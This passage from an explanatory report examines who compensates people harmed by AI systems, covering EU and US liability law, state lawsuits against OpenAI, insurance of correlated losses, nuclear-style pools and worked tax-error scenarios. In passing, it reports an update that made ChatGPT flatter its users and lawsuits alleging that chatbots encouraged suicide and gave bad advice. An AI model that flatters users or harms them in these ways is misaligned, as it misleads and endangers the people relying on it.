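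The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. A victim might be able to sue the state for being late, but that is a harder case. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless the provider later modifies it substantially, possibly through an update.

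A second law would have helped some of the people whom the directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue for carelessness under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed carelessness if a company refused. If a claimant proved carelessness, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI system's harmful output.

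The proposal covered any loss that national law covered, including pure economic loss in countries that compensate it, so it might have helped the shop owner a little. But she would still have had to prove carelessness. She probably could not have used the disclosure rule either, because a tax assistant probably would not have counted as high-risk.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. But the Act relies on safety duties and fines, and gives victims no right to compensation. It can help them indirectly, because a court could presume that a product was defective if it breached one of the Act's safety rules.

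### Negligence in the United States

American product liability is mainly state law, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a harm the law recognises.

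American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be likely to prevent. If a $1 million test would reduce the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would probably be negligent.

For most victims of a systemic failure, the main obstacle is the duty of care. Developers have a general duty not to injure people physically through carelessness, but a duty to avoid financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a customer. He argues that under current negligence law nobody would have to compensate the customer, a gap he calls a "remedial black hole".

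He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This would help the defrauded customer but not someone who paid a penalty because of a wrong tax date, since an honest mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. He also suggests a duty based on people's clear expectations of safety, which might help the taxpayer if a court thought users were entitled to rely on a tax app for filing dates.

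Proving carelessness is also expensive, even when the model's behaviour was obviously wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer negligent just because its model had clearly malfunctioned. A stronger version of his rule would presume the developer was at fault, as the EU already does for officially approved certificate authorities.

Many legal scholars prefer strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it covers more situations. Product liability generally depends on a company selling or distributing something, so it could fail to cover harm from a stolen model or one the developer was still using internally.

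He also argues that strict liability could discourage developers from offering capabilities that mostly benefit other people. Suppose a tool that finds security flaws would earn its developer $10 million and save the public $100 million, but would cause $30 million of harm even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by releasing the tool, so it probably would not, although the public would be better off with it. Under negligence, the developer could release the tool and keep the $10 million, but the victims would bear the $30 million of harm themselves, which is a serious weakness if the aim is compensation.

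Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough on its own. A developer that looks for dangers and writes them down creates evidence for future claimants, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from looking. He wants regulators or independent experts to check how developers investigate risks before anyone is harmed.

The best-known cases so far involve death or serious psychological harm. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so the courts did not decide who was liable.

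### What the states' lawsuits could pay

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public. Eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation in the October suits is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful. Most of the examples in the suits involve physical danger, such as encouragement of suicide and bad medical advice, but some involve financial harm, such as poor tax advice.

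Much of the money at stake in eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI would go to the states themselves. They are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $50,000 per violation.

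Florida's suit could do more for victims because the Attorney General is seeking damages on behalf of the state's people. According to State AG Report, the claim also includes restitution, which can mean returning money to the people who lost it. But *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, from OpenClassActions, points out that users have no fund to apply to. If Florida wins or settles, a court or the settlement will have to determine whether individuals get anything and who qualifies.

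The sums could be large. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before eight states sued OpenAI.

### Laws that states have passed

Some states have passed narrower laws. California's AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a small loss may be worth suing over.

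Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives individuals no new right to sue. An operator that breaks the law faces penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to a total of $500,000, or actual damages if those are higher. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but these laws give victims no right to compensation.

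### A bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures to adapt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ basic calculations in a training run. Their models must have caused one of the following:

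- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose failure would do severe damage to the state's economy or security.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months.

These thresholds exclude most failures that cost many people a little money each. If a million people each lost $40, nobody could claim. Victims of a flaw that caused $900 million of property damage would also get no help from the bill, but if the damage were $1.1 billion, the developer would be strictly liable for all of it. People who sued early might not know whether the total damage would reach the threshold.

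The infrastructure category could cover some financial losses. If an AI agent shut down a payment network, shops might try to claim for lost sales. The bill does not say whether pure economic loss counts, so the shops would probably have to argue that point in court.

Under the bill, if several large developers contributed to a model, victims could claim full compensation from any one of them. That developer could then recover a fair share from the others. Deployers, cloud companies and users would not be liable under the bill, though they could be under other laws. Nuclear law goes further by directing all claims to one party.

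The bill would also void contract terms that make deployers cover the developer's liability or that force victims into arbitration instead of court. A court might strike down the arbitration rule, because federal law generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements.

### Open models, innovation and proof

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets anyone run and change the model. Under the bill, the developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or a version of it, caused in the next five years. A small company that removed the safety features would not be liable under the bill, because it would not have trained a large enough model. The original developer could therefore have to pay for what that company did. Developers might stop releasing weights, which would hurt researchers and small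 firms that depend on them.

Supporters can reply that a developer should consider the risks before releasing weights, because it can't recall them afterward. The bill limits liability to very large developers and to catastrophes, and the liability ends after five years. The requirement that harm be foreseeable may not limit liability much further, since it is well known that people remove safety features from open models.

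Ramakrishnan's argument about public benefits also applies to the bill. How much the bill would discourage innovation depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can estimate well. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected cost is $1 million a year, which a large AI company would barely notice. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $100 million a year, and it seems reasonable for the developer to slow down.

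Some in the AI industry are open to new liability rules. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The bill's biggest practical weakness is that victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm, even though they would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose an attacker uses three models to plan an attack on a power grid. Victims would have to find out which models helped and whether the attack would have failed without them. A developer may have records of what people did on its own servers, but not of what someone did with downloaded weights. Making developers jointly liable helps only after victims have proved that at least one of the models played a part. The bill could help victims more by adopting the EU's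 rules on disclosure and presumed causation.

### One case for a million people

Most people who lose €40 will not use these rights on their own. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets an approved consumer organisation or public body sue on behalf of a group, including for claims under the new product rules. Each country decides whether its residents must sign up or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always sign up. If the action succeeds, consumers can receive compensation without suing separately.

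The directive covers only consumers and only breaches of certain EU laws. The shop owner was using the tax app for her business, so she could not join a group action under it. A consumer could, but only to claim for losses that the law already covers.

European cases can be fairly quick when the claims are large and similar. In November 2018 a German consumer federation used an earlier national law to sue Volkswagen over software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen settled in February 2020 for about €830 million, which gave roughly 260,000 owners between €1,350 and €6,257 each, depending largely on the car's age and model. Owners could prove their claims with registration papers, but few users of a faulty AI model would have such simple evidence.

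In an American class action, one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position. If the claim is for damages, the judge normally has the members notified, and they are included unless they opt out. The judge first has to agree that the claims have enough in common. Claims over an outage or a faulty update could meet this test, because the main question would be what the provider did. Claims over wrong answers are harder to combine, because each user asked something different and relied on the answer in a different way. Many companies' terms also require customers to bring claims individually in arbitration, which can prevent a class action.

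A class action against an AI provider can lead to large payments when the law sets the amount. In 2025, about a year after authors sued, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies of books. That came to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. American copyright law provides fixed ranges of damages, so the authors did not have to prove what each copy had cost them, and their lawyers could draw up a list of the books. Users who received a bad answer usually have to prove their losses, and their lawyers usually can't draw up a similar list of claims.

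Small consumer claims tend to take longer and pay less. In the Equifax and Mastercard cases, people waited at least five years for small sums.

Suppose a million Americans each lose $40 because of a faulty model, and the provider settles for $20 million. If the lawyers receive a quarter, a common starting point for American judges, and administration costs $1 million, that leaves $14 million for the victims. Automatic payments would give each person $14, or 35% of their loss. If people had to file claims instead, perhaps 4% would, the average in the Federal Trade Commission's study. Each claimant could then recover the full $40, but the group as a whole would recover only 4% of its loss.

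Automatic payment requires a list of who was affected. The deployer usually has its customers' names and payment details, while the provider may be the only one that knows which requests the fault affected. A court or settlement would therefore have to make the two companies combine their records.

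## Insurance, industry pools and state backstops for correlated losses

A victim who wins in court is compensated only if the defendant can pay. After a car crash or a burst pipe, the money usually comes from an insurer, which collects premiums from many customers and expects only a few of them to suffer a loss in any one year. But a flaw in a foundation model could cause losses for most of an insurer's customers in the same week.

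### A thousand firms, one model

Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of losing €1 million this year because of an AI fault. An insurer that covers all of them should expect to pay €10 million, or €10,000 per firm.

If the losses are independent, the total will rarely be far from the €10 million average. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, is €1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about €3.1 million. With €20 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in all but about two years in a thousand.

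Now suppose all the firms use the same model and lose money only if it fails. The expected total loss is still €10 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying €1 billion. It needs access to €1 billion to cover the claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the insurer's costs rise by €50 million a year, or €50,000 per firm. Each firm would have to pay about €60,000 to insure against an average loss of €10,000, and most would go uninsured.

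Real cases fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times what it would be if losses were independent. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies it by about seven, to €22 million.

An insurer can spread the risk of correlated losses from hurricanes in Florida by also covering earthquakes in Japan. AI risk is harder to spread because firms across countries and industries use the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of deployments to three providers. It also lists events that could affect every provider's customers, such as an outage at a major cloud company or a court ruling that suddenly expands AI developers' liability. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

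Two correlated computer failures have hit insurers without destabilising the cyber insurance market. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that NotPetya, a cyberattack that spread worldwide in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion, and that CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion. But Delta alone put its CrowdStrike loss at $500 million, so insurers probably coped partly because their policies did not cover most of the damage.

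### What insurers cover and what they exclude

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of AI insurance. It compares 55 threats, from invented answers to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer said it covered the threat, said it excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no public position. They used AI models to help find sources and settled disagreements by discussion.

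Insurers had no public position in 68% of combinations. Of the other 461, they claimed to cover the threat in 53%, left coverage unclear in 28% and excluded it in 20%.

The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers worked from public material such as product pages and did not see the contracts. They counted a threat as covered if an advertisement mentioned it, even if the contract might exclude it. They also had no data on claims. A companion study they cite suggests that what insurers offer doesn't closely match the incidents that occur. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets less accurate as the world changes, although none of the 3,054 recorded incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat.

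No public product covered the combined losses of many firms from one model's failure. A firm might be able to claim under its own policy, since the wording of a few products was ambiguous. But its insurer would have no protection if thousands of other customers claimed at once.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently limit this risk by capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars per policy and by excluding losses such as those from large outages at a model's provider. Such an exclusion can be hard to apply when a model gives wrong answers. Insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so the insurer would have to show whether the model or the deployer caused the mistake, just as the shop owner with the wrong tax date would.

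Some insurers have excluded AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI on 1 January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage. W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion in late 2025 for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others have filed exclusions too. An insurer that files an exclusion with a regulator may not put it in every policy.

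Berkley's exclusion matters more than Verisk's for people who lose only money. A wrong tax date doesn't injure anyone, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered the penalty anyway. A professional liability policy might have covered it, and a small software firm without one may be unable to pay its customers.

### Six ways to share the loss

Leung and colleagues list six arrangements that could help if a widely used model fails, in the order they expect them to appear. The order reflects how easily each could form, not how well it would work.

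| Order | Arrangement | How it helps | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Providers cover some of their customers' legal claims | Reduces uncertainty about copyright claims | Does nothing about correlated losses |
| 2 | Deployers use a second provider | Fewer firms fail together | The backup has to work when needed |
| 3 | Firms set up an insurer that they own | Members keep small losses and buy cover for large ones | Works best if members face similar risks |
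| 4 | Insurers share large losses through a pool | Spreads one event across many insurers | Hard to define which losses belong in it |
| 5 | Investors buy catastrophe bonds | Brings in money from outside the insurance industry | No agreed event that triggers payment |
| 6 | The state pays above a set amount | Can cover losses too large for private firms | Political resistance, and carelessness by those it protects |

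Providers' promises and second suppliers already exist, but neither gives downstream users a new source of compensation. The arrangements that could pay for a very large failure will be the last to develop, possibly only after one has happened.

A catastrophe bond sets money aside before a disaster. Investors might put €100 million into a trust and receive interest unless a specified disaster occurs, in which case the trust pays the money to the insurer. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues, because tying up the full amount is expensive.

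Disasters are harder to define for AI catastrophe bonds than for earthquake bonds, which can use a magnitude that anyone can look up. An AI bond that paid out after a 12-hour outage would not have covered OpenAI's seven-hour disruption in July 2026, however much it cost customers. Nor would it have covered the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, because the service was running normally. Basing payouts on actual insurance claims would be more accurate, but adding up the claims could take months. Using the provider's own incident report would be faster, but the provider might then be less candid about what went wrong.

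### How American nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers had almost no record of accidents to base prices on. Congress created a system to address this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has revised it several times since.

1. Claims lead to one source of money. The operator's cover also pays for other companies that are liable for an accident, such as a supplier of faulty parts. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator.
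2. The operator of each large plant must have about $500 million of insurance. It buys this from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
3. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors pay. Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, each reactor can owe up to about $158 million per accident, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With about 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion before the surcharge. Trout and colleagues use an older figure of about $13 billion.
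4. Liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if the money runs out, but victims have no guaranteed claim to more.

Collecting money after an accident avoids much of the cost of keeping billions in reserve, but it delays payment. Operators owe at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so the industry could supply around $2.3 billion annually. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and victims would have to wait unless someone lent the money.

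The first layer worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later paid lost wages and other claims. The total, including legal costs, was about $71 million. Payments from the other operators, the part of the system most relevant to correlated AI losses, have never been used because no accident has been large enough to require them.

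That part also depends on most reactors continuing to earn money after one fails. An equivalent for AI should therefore collect from the providers, because the deployers that use the failed model would have just lost money.

### Applying the nuclear model to AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the type of threat or what was harmed, such as a power grid. Victims could claim only from the developer, which would have to carry insurance and would have its liability capped. The Future of Life Institute's model bill also proposes strict liability for catastrophes, but lets victims pursue other companies under other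 laws.

Trout argues that a liability cap takes little from victims if it exceeds what the developer could pay. Compulsory insurance would also turn an uncertain future bill into a definite annual cost. This could be useful because the fastest-growing developers may be those that most underestimate the danger.

The comparison between AI developers and nuclear operators is weakest on who controls the risk. A nuclear operator runs its own plant, but an AI developer does not run the hospital or bank that uses its model. If a hospital ignored clear warnings, it would seem wrong for the developer alone to pay. The developer could pay the victims and then recover some of the money from the hospital, much as British banks refund a fraud victim before billing the firm that received the money. This would keep the victim's claim simple while still making a careless deployer pay part of the compensation.

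### When compulsory insurance makes developers safer

Insurance can make customers less careful, but insurers try to prevent this by inspecting them, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore basic precautions. Whether compulsory insurance improves safety depends on whether these measures outweigh the added carelessness. Trout compares two possible laws.

| | Broad, shallow law | Narrow, deep law |
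| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent losses | Specific catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | At least about $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude the specified catastrophes |
| Insuring through a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
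| Expected effect on safety | Little or none | Potentially large |

Under the broad law, insurers would compete for new customers, perhaps by charging too little, and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. They would have little reason to study each small customer, and an insurer that paid to make a customer safer might lose that customer to a cheaper rival. The largest AI companies would use insurers they already own, so no outsider would check them.

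Under the narrow law, one insurer would have a lot of money at stake and only a few customers to watch. It could afford to employ specialists and pay for safety research. Trout cites some supporting evidence from studies of pollution insurance. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seemed to make them safer. AI developers may respond differently, and nobody has tried such a law on them.

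An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If developers were liable only for carelessness, an insurer that covered all of them could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout prefers strict liability partly because the insurer could then save money only by preventing harm.

The law that seems more likely to improve safety would not help most of the people discussed so far. It covers only catastrophes, and a shop owner who pays a €300 penalty has not suffered one. Under the broad law, an insurer could pay her claim against the software firm, if the policy covered financial losses and she could prove her case. A government that wanted to improve safety and also compensate people like her would probably need two separate rules.

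### An insurer owned by the AI companies

Private insurers might refuse to sell the cover that the narrow law requires. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for policies of a few hundred million dollars, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He thinks there might be no sellers for policies much above $500 million.

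He suggests that governments encourage the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the companies refused, governments could force existing insurers to create a pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

A mutual's members know the technology and would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have good reason to check on one another. They would also share the savings from safety research. American nuclear operators have a mutual for some of their risks, and its members must join an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the company's board and the nuclear regulator. According to Trout, two of the company's top executives were dismissed as a result.

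The AI industry has far fewer companies to share the cost than the nuclear industry does. If five developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that, but a smaller company might not be able to, and if one defaulted, the others would each owe $3.75 billion. Several could also fail together, because their models share errors and one method of attack may work on all of them. A five-member mutual would therefore spread risk poorly. It could still improve inspections and use the richest companies' money to back the weaker ones, but the richest companies may not want to join on those terms.

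The members of an AI mutual would also be fierce competitors, and an inspector would need to see some of their most valuable secrets. Nuclear operators have less to lose by sharing what they know because they mostly sell electricity in different places. The mutual could use independent inspectors, but it would then benefit less from its members' expertise.

Setting the price would be difficult with so little history. Trout finds that insurers have priced unfamiliar risks fairly well once they recognised them. They did badly with terrorism before 2001 and with business closures in the pandemic because they had not seriously considered those risks. Nuclear insurance has been profitable for decades, but large accidents are so rare that the profits are weak evidence that the price was right. Reactors also change slowly, while an AI company may replace its main model several times a year. The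 law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff draw on the record of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), and doubt that insurers can measure how risky each AI company is. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that insurers could still charge larger-scale companies more and require specific precautions.

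### Funds that pay when nobody is liable

Liability insurance pays only if the insured company is liable. If nobody could have foreseen what an AI system did, a court may find that nobody was at fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes for such cases, and for cases where a lawsuit would be too complicated or expensive. The proposed schemes are modelled on those that repay customers when a bank fails.

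Each industry, such as healthcare or finance, would have its own fund. AI companies would have to join, because otherwise the riskiest ones might be the most eager to join. They would pay in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. The paper leaves open which losses would count and how much victims would receive, although it notes a widespread view that guarantee schemes should cover only substantial losses, which would probably exclude losses of €40.

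A fund suits a steady flow of unrelated accidents better than one large failure. If the 1,000 firms in the earlier example paid in their combined expected loss of €10 million a year, the fund would have €100 million after ten years, ignoring interest. If the model then failed and caused €1 billion of losses, victims would get ten cents for each euro lost.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi considered a crisis that could empty the funds highly unlikely. That was more plausible in 2021, when fewer businesses relied on a few general-purpose models. Separate funds for each industry would not help much now, because one faulty model could produce claims in healthcare, finance and law at the same time. The funds could borrow and repay the loans from later contributions, as long as lenders believed the AI companies would still be able to pay.

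Funds can also make companies careless. Trout criticises the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much as a careless one. Contributions based on risk would help, if the fund could measure that risk. The fund could also pay victims first and then recover the money from any company at fault.

Refusing to pay claims is a bad way to punish carelessness, because it can leave victims with nothing. DigiNotar's insurer refused all cover after the company hid its break-in. A compulsory scheme should require insurers to pay victims despite the customer's misconduct, as many countries already do with car insurance.

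### Losses above the ceiling

The Fukushima disaster suggests that losses from a nuclear accident can far exceed a ceiling on compensation. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation, which it could do only because the state provided financing. The American system would have supplied about a quarter of that amount before Congress had to decide what to do about the rest.

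A cap on AI developers' liability could cause the same problem. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. With a $200 billion cap, someone else would have to cover up to about $180 billion unless the developer could pay it.

The state is the obvious backstop for correlated losses, and the United States already provides one for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew so much cover that major construction projects stopped. Since 2002 the government has promised to share the cost of attacks that it certifies, provided insurers' combined losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its relevant premiums, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion.

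The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise. Trout and colleagues call it a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They would require something from AI companies in return, such as security measures or a premium. A premium seems fair, since taxpayers would take on part of the companies' risk, but the government would find it at least as hard to price as insurers do.

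A backstop like the terrorism programme pays insurers, so it helps only people with a claim on an insurance policy. If insurers kept excluding AI, they would have few AI losses for the government to share. The government would also have to require insurers to offer AI cover, as the terrorism programme does for terrorism, or pay victims directly.

### The state as payer after the event

Governments sometimes pay victims directly without having promised to. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran argues that they should plan such payments for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company tests new technology on real people while the regulator relaxes some rules. Tran thinks the state should share the cost of any harm because it allows these tests and learns from them. Tran proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on those for vaccine injuries. None of the five programmes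 Tran compares clearly accepts state liability, and Utah's expressly excludes it.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen without a plan. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran them repay the false shortfalls, and it prosecuted hundreds of people for crimes such as theft and false accounting. Many lost their businesses or homes, and some went to prison.

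Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence it wasn't. The sub-postmasters therefore had to find faults in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could fully inspect. A group of 555 sued, and in December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million, which left each claimant roughly £21,000.

The government later funded several compensation schemes. Many claimants who had not been convicted could choose a fixed £75,000 or have their full losses assessed, while people whose convictions had been overturned could choose £600,000. By June 2025 the schemes had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,300 people, an average of about £140,000. Some claimants had waited more than 20 years, and others had died before receiving anything. The fixed payments helped speed up compensation, but people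 with larger losses still had to document events from long ago.

Taxpayers paid almost all of the cost. Fujitsu said in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but it had not agreed on an amount by the end of 2025. If a law or contract had already set the supplier's share, the government could have paid the victims and billed Fujitsu.

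## Which designs would work for foundation models

Britain had to design compensation for the sub-postmasters after the harm was done. Payment, identity and certificate schemes set their terms in advance, which works only under certain conditions. Five matter most:

- An observable trigger. Someone besides the victim can tell that a failure happened, and when.
- A loss that records can show. A bank statement or similar document proves the amount.
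- Members bound by common rules. The firms involved have to accept the same decisions about who pays.
- A payer able to prevent the failure. The bill goes to a firm that could have avoided it.
- A payer able to pay everyone at once. The money is there even if all the claims arrive in the same week.

| Condition | Designs that depend on it most | Do foundation models meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
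| Observable trigger | Tariff, pool | Yes for outages, sometimes for faulty versions, rarely for a single wrong answer |
| Recorded loss | Refund | Yes for payments; elsewhere, records may show the loss but not the model's part in it |
| Common rules | Removal, pool, refunds that several firms share | Only under someone else's rulebook, such as a card network's |
| Payer able to prevent the failure | Liability split by role, presumed fault | The provider for outages and faulty versions; the provider, the deployer or both for wrong answers |
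| Payer able to pay everyone at once | Refund, tariff, pool | Large providers for moderate losses, but not small deployers |

No design needs all five. A tariff works without proof of loss, and a browser maker can remove a certificate authority without finding any victims. A capped warranty stays affordable in a systemic failure only because its payouts are so small.

### One tax error, seven designs

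In an invented case, a provider releases a model version that gives the wrong figure for a country's tax allowance. Two million people see it, most of them in tax apps that other firms built, before the provider restores the old version. Most lose nothing, because they check the figure or it makes no difference to their tax. But 100,000 people pay a penalty of €80 each, and 200 others lose €50,000 each on business decisions that relied on the figure. The losses total €18 million.

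| Design | A person who lost €80 gets | A person who lost €50,000 gets | Total payout | Share of losses repaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund of up to €85,000 per claim | €80 | €50,000 | €18 million | 100% |
| The same refund with a €100 excess | Nothing | €49,900 | €9.98 million | 55% |
| Flat €5 for every affected user | €5 | €5 | €10 million | 3% |
| Warranty capped at €100,000 in total | €0.44 | €278 | €100,000 | 0.6% |
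| Presumed fault, if only the 200 sue and all win | Nothing | €50,000 | €10 million | 56% |
| Removal of the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

The refund pays everyone in full only if victims can prove reliance, meaning that they acted on the model's answer. A tax office's notice proves the penalty and the app's log proves the answer, but neither proves that the answer led to the penalty. A scheme could accept the two documents together as enough proof. If 1% of the 1.9 million unharmed users had received an €80 penalty for an unrelated reason, they could claim too, adding about €1.5 million to the bill. That seems worth paying to avoid investigating 100,000 small claims. For the €50,000 claims, someone would have to check what each person did.

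An excess like the one British banks may deduct would reduce every small claim to zero. The flat €5 payment is quick, but about €9.5 million of the €10 million goes to people who lost nothing. The warranty figures assume that all victims share the money in proportion to their losses. If the warranty paid claims in the order they arrived, as SSL.com's does, the first two people with large losses would use it up.

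Liability split by role is missing from the table because its result depends on a dispute over who was responsible. The provider released the faulty version, but the app firms could have taken the allowance from an official table. If the victims used 50 different apps, there could be 50 such disputes. It would be simpler to follow the British scam rule and have each app firm pay its own customers, then bill the provider. The average app firm would owe €360,000. If it had paid the provider €120,000 in fees over the past year, the standard liability cap would limit its recovery to €120,000, and a small firm might not survive losing the other €240,000. A law that made app firms pay first would therefore have to override those caps.

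Presumed fault would require the provider, which holds the test records, to prove that it had been careful. This would help the 200 people with enough at stake to sue, but they would get nothing if the provider's tests had been reasonable. In many countries they would also need an exception to the usual bar on claims for pure economic loss. A lawsuit would cost each of the other 100,000 people more than the €80 they have at stake.

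A pool determines who funds the payments but not who receives them, so it would need to adopt one of the other rules for that. Five providers sharing €18 million would owe €3.6 million each, and any of the largest providers could afford the whole sum alone. A pool becomes useful when losses are hundreds of times larger, but those are also the losses most likely to hit several members together. Such losses would not be independent, and independence is one of the six criteria for insurability that Leung and colleagues use.

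Combining two designs gives the best result in the tax case. The provider could quickly refund documented losses up to €500 per person, at a cost of about €8.1 million. That would repay the 100,000 in full and give the other 200 people €500 each. The 200 could then claim the remaining €9.9 million under presumed fault. Accepting the €500 should not prevent them from making the larger claim.

### If the model stops, or an attacker takes over

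If the same model stops working for ten hours on a weekday, the flat €5 looks much better, because all two million users have lost the service and nobody has to prove reliance. A refund rule would not help because there is nothing to refund, and removing the model would only prolong the outage.

An AI provider that controlled the definition of an outage could avoid triggering compensation, much as the euro area's central banks could keep late payments within the same business day by extending the day. It would be safer to measure outages using deployers' own error logs or an independent monitoring company. A deployer that loses €500,000 would still need a backup model or insurance, because a flat payment would be far too small to cover the loss.

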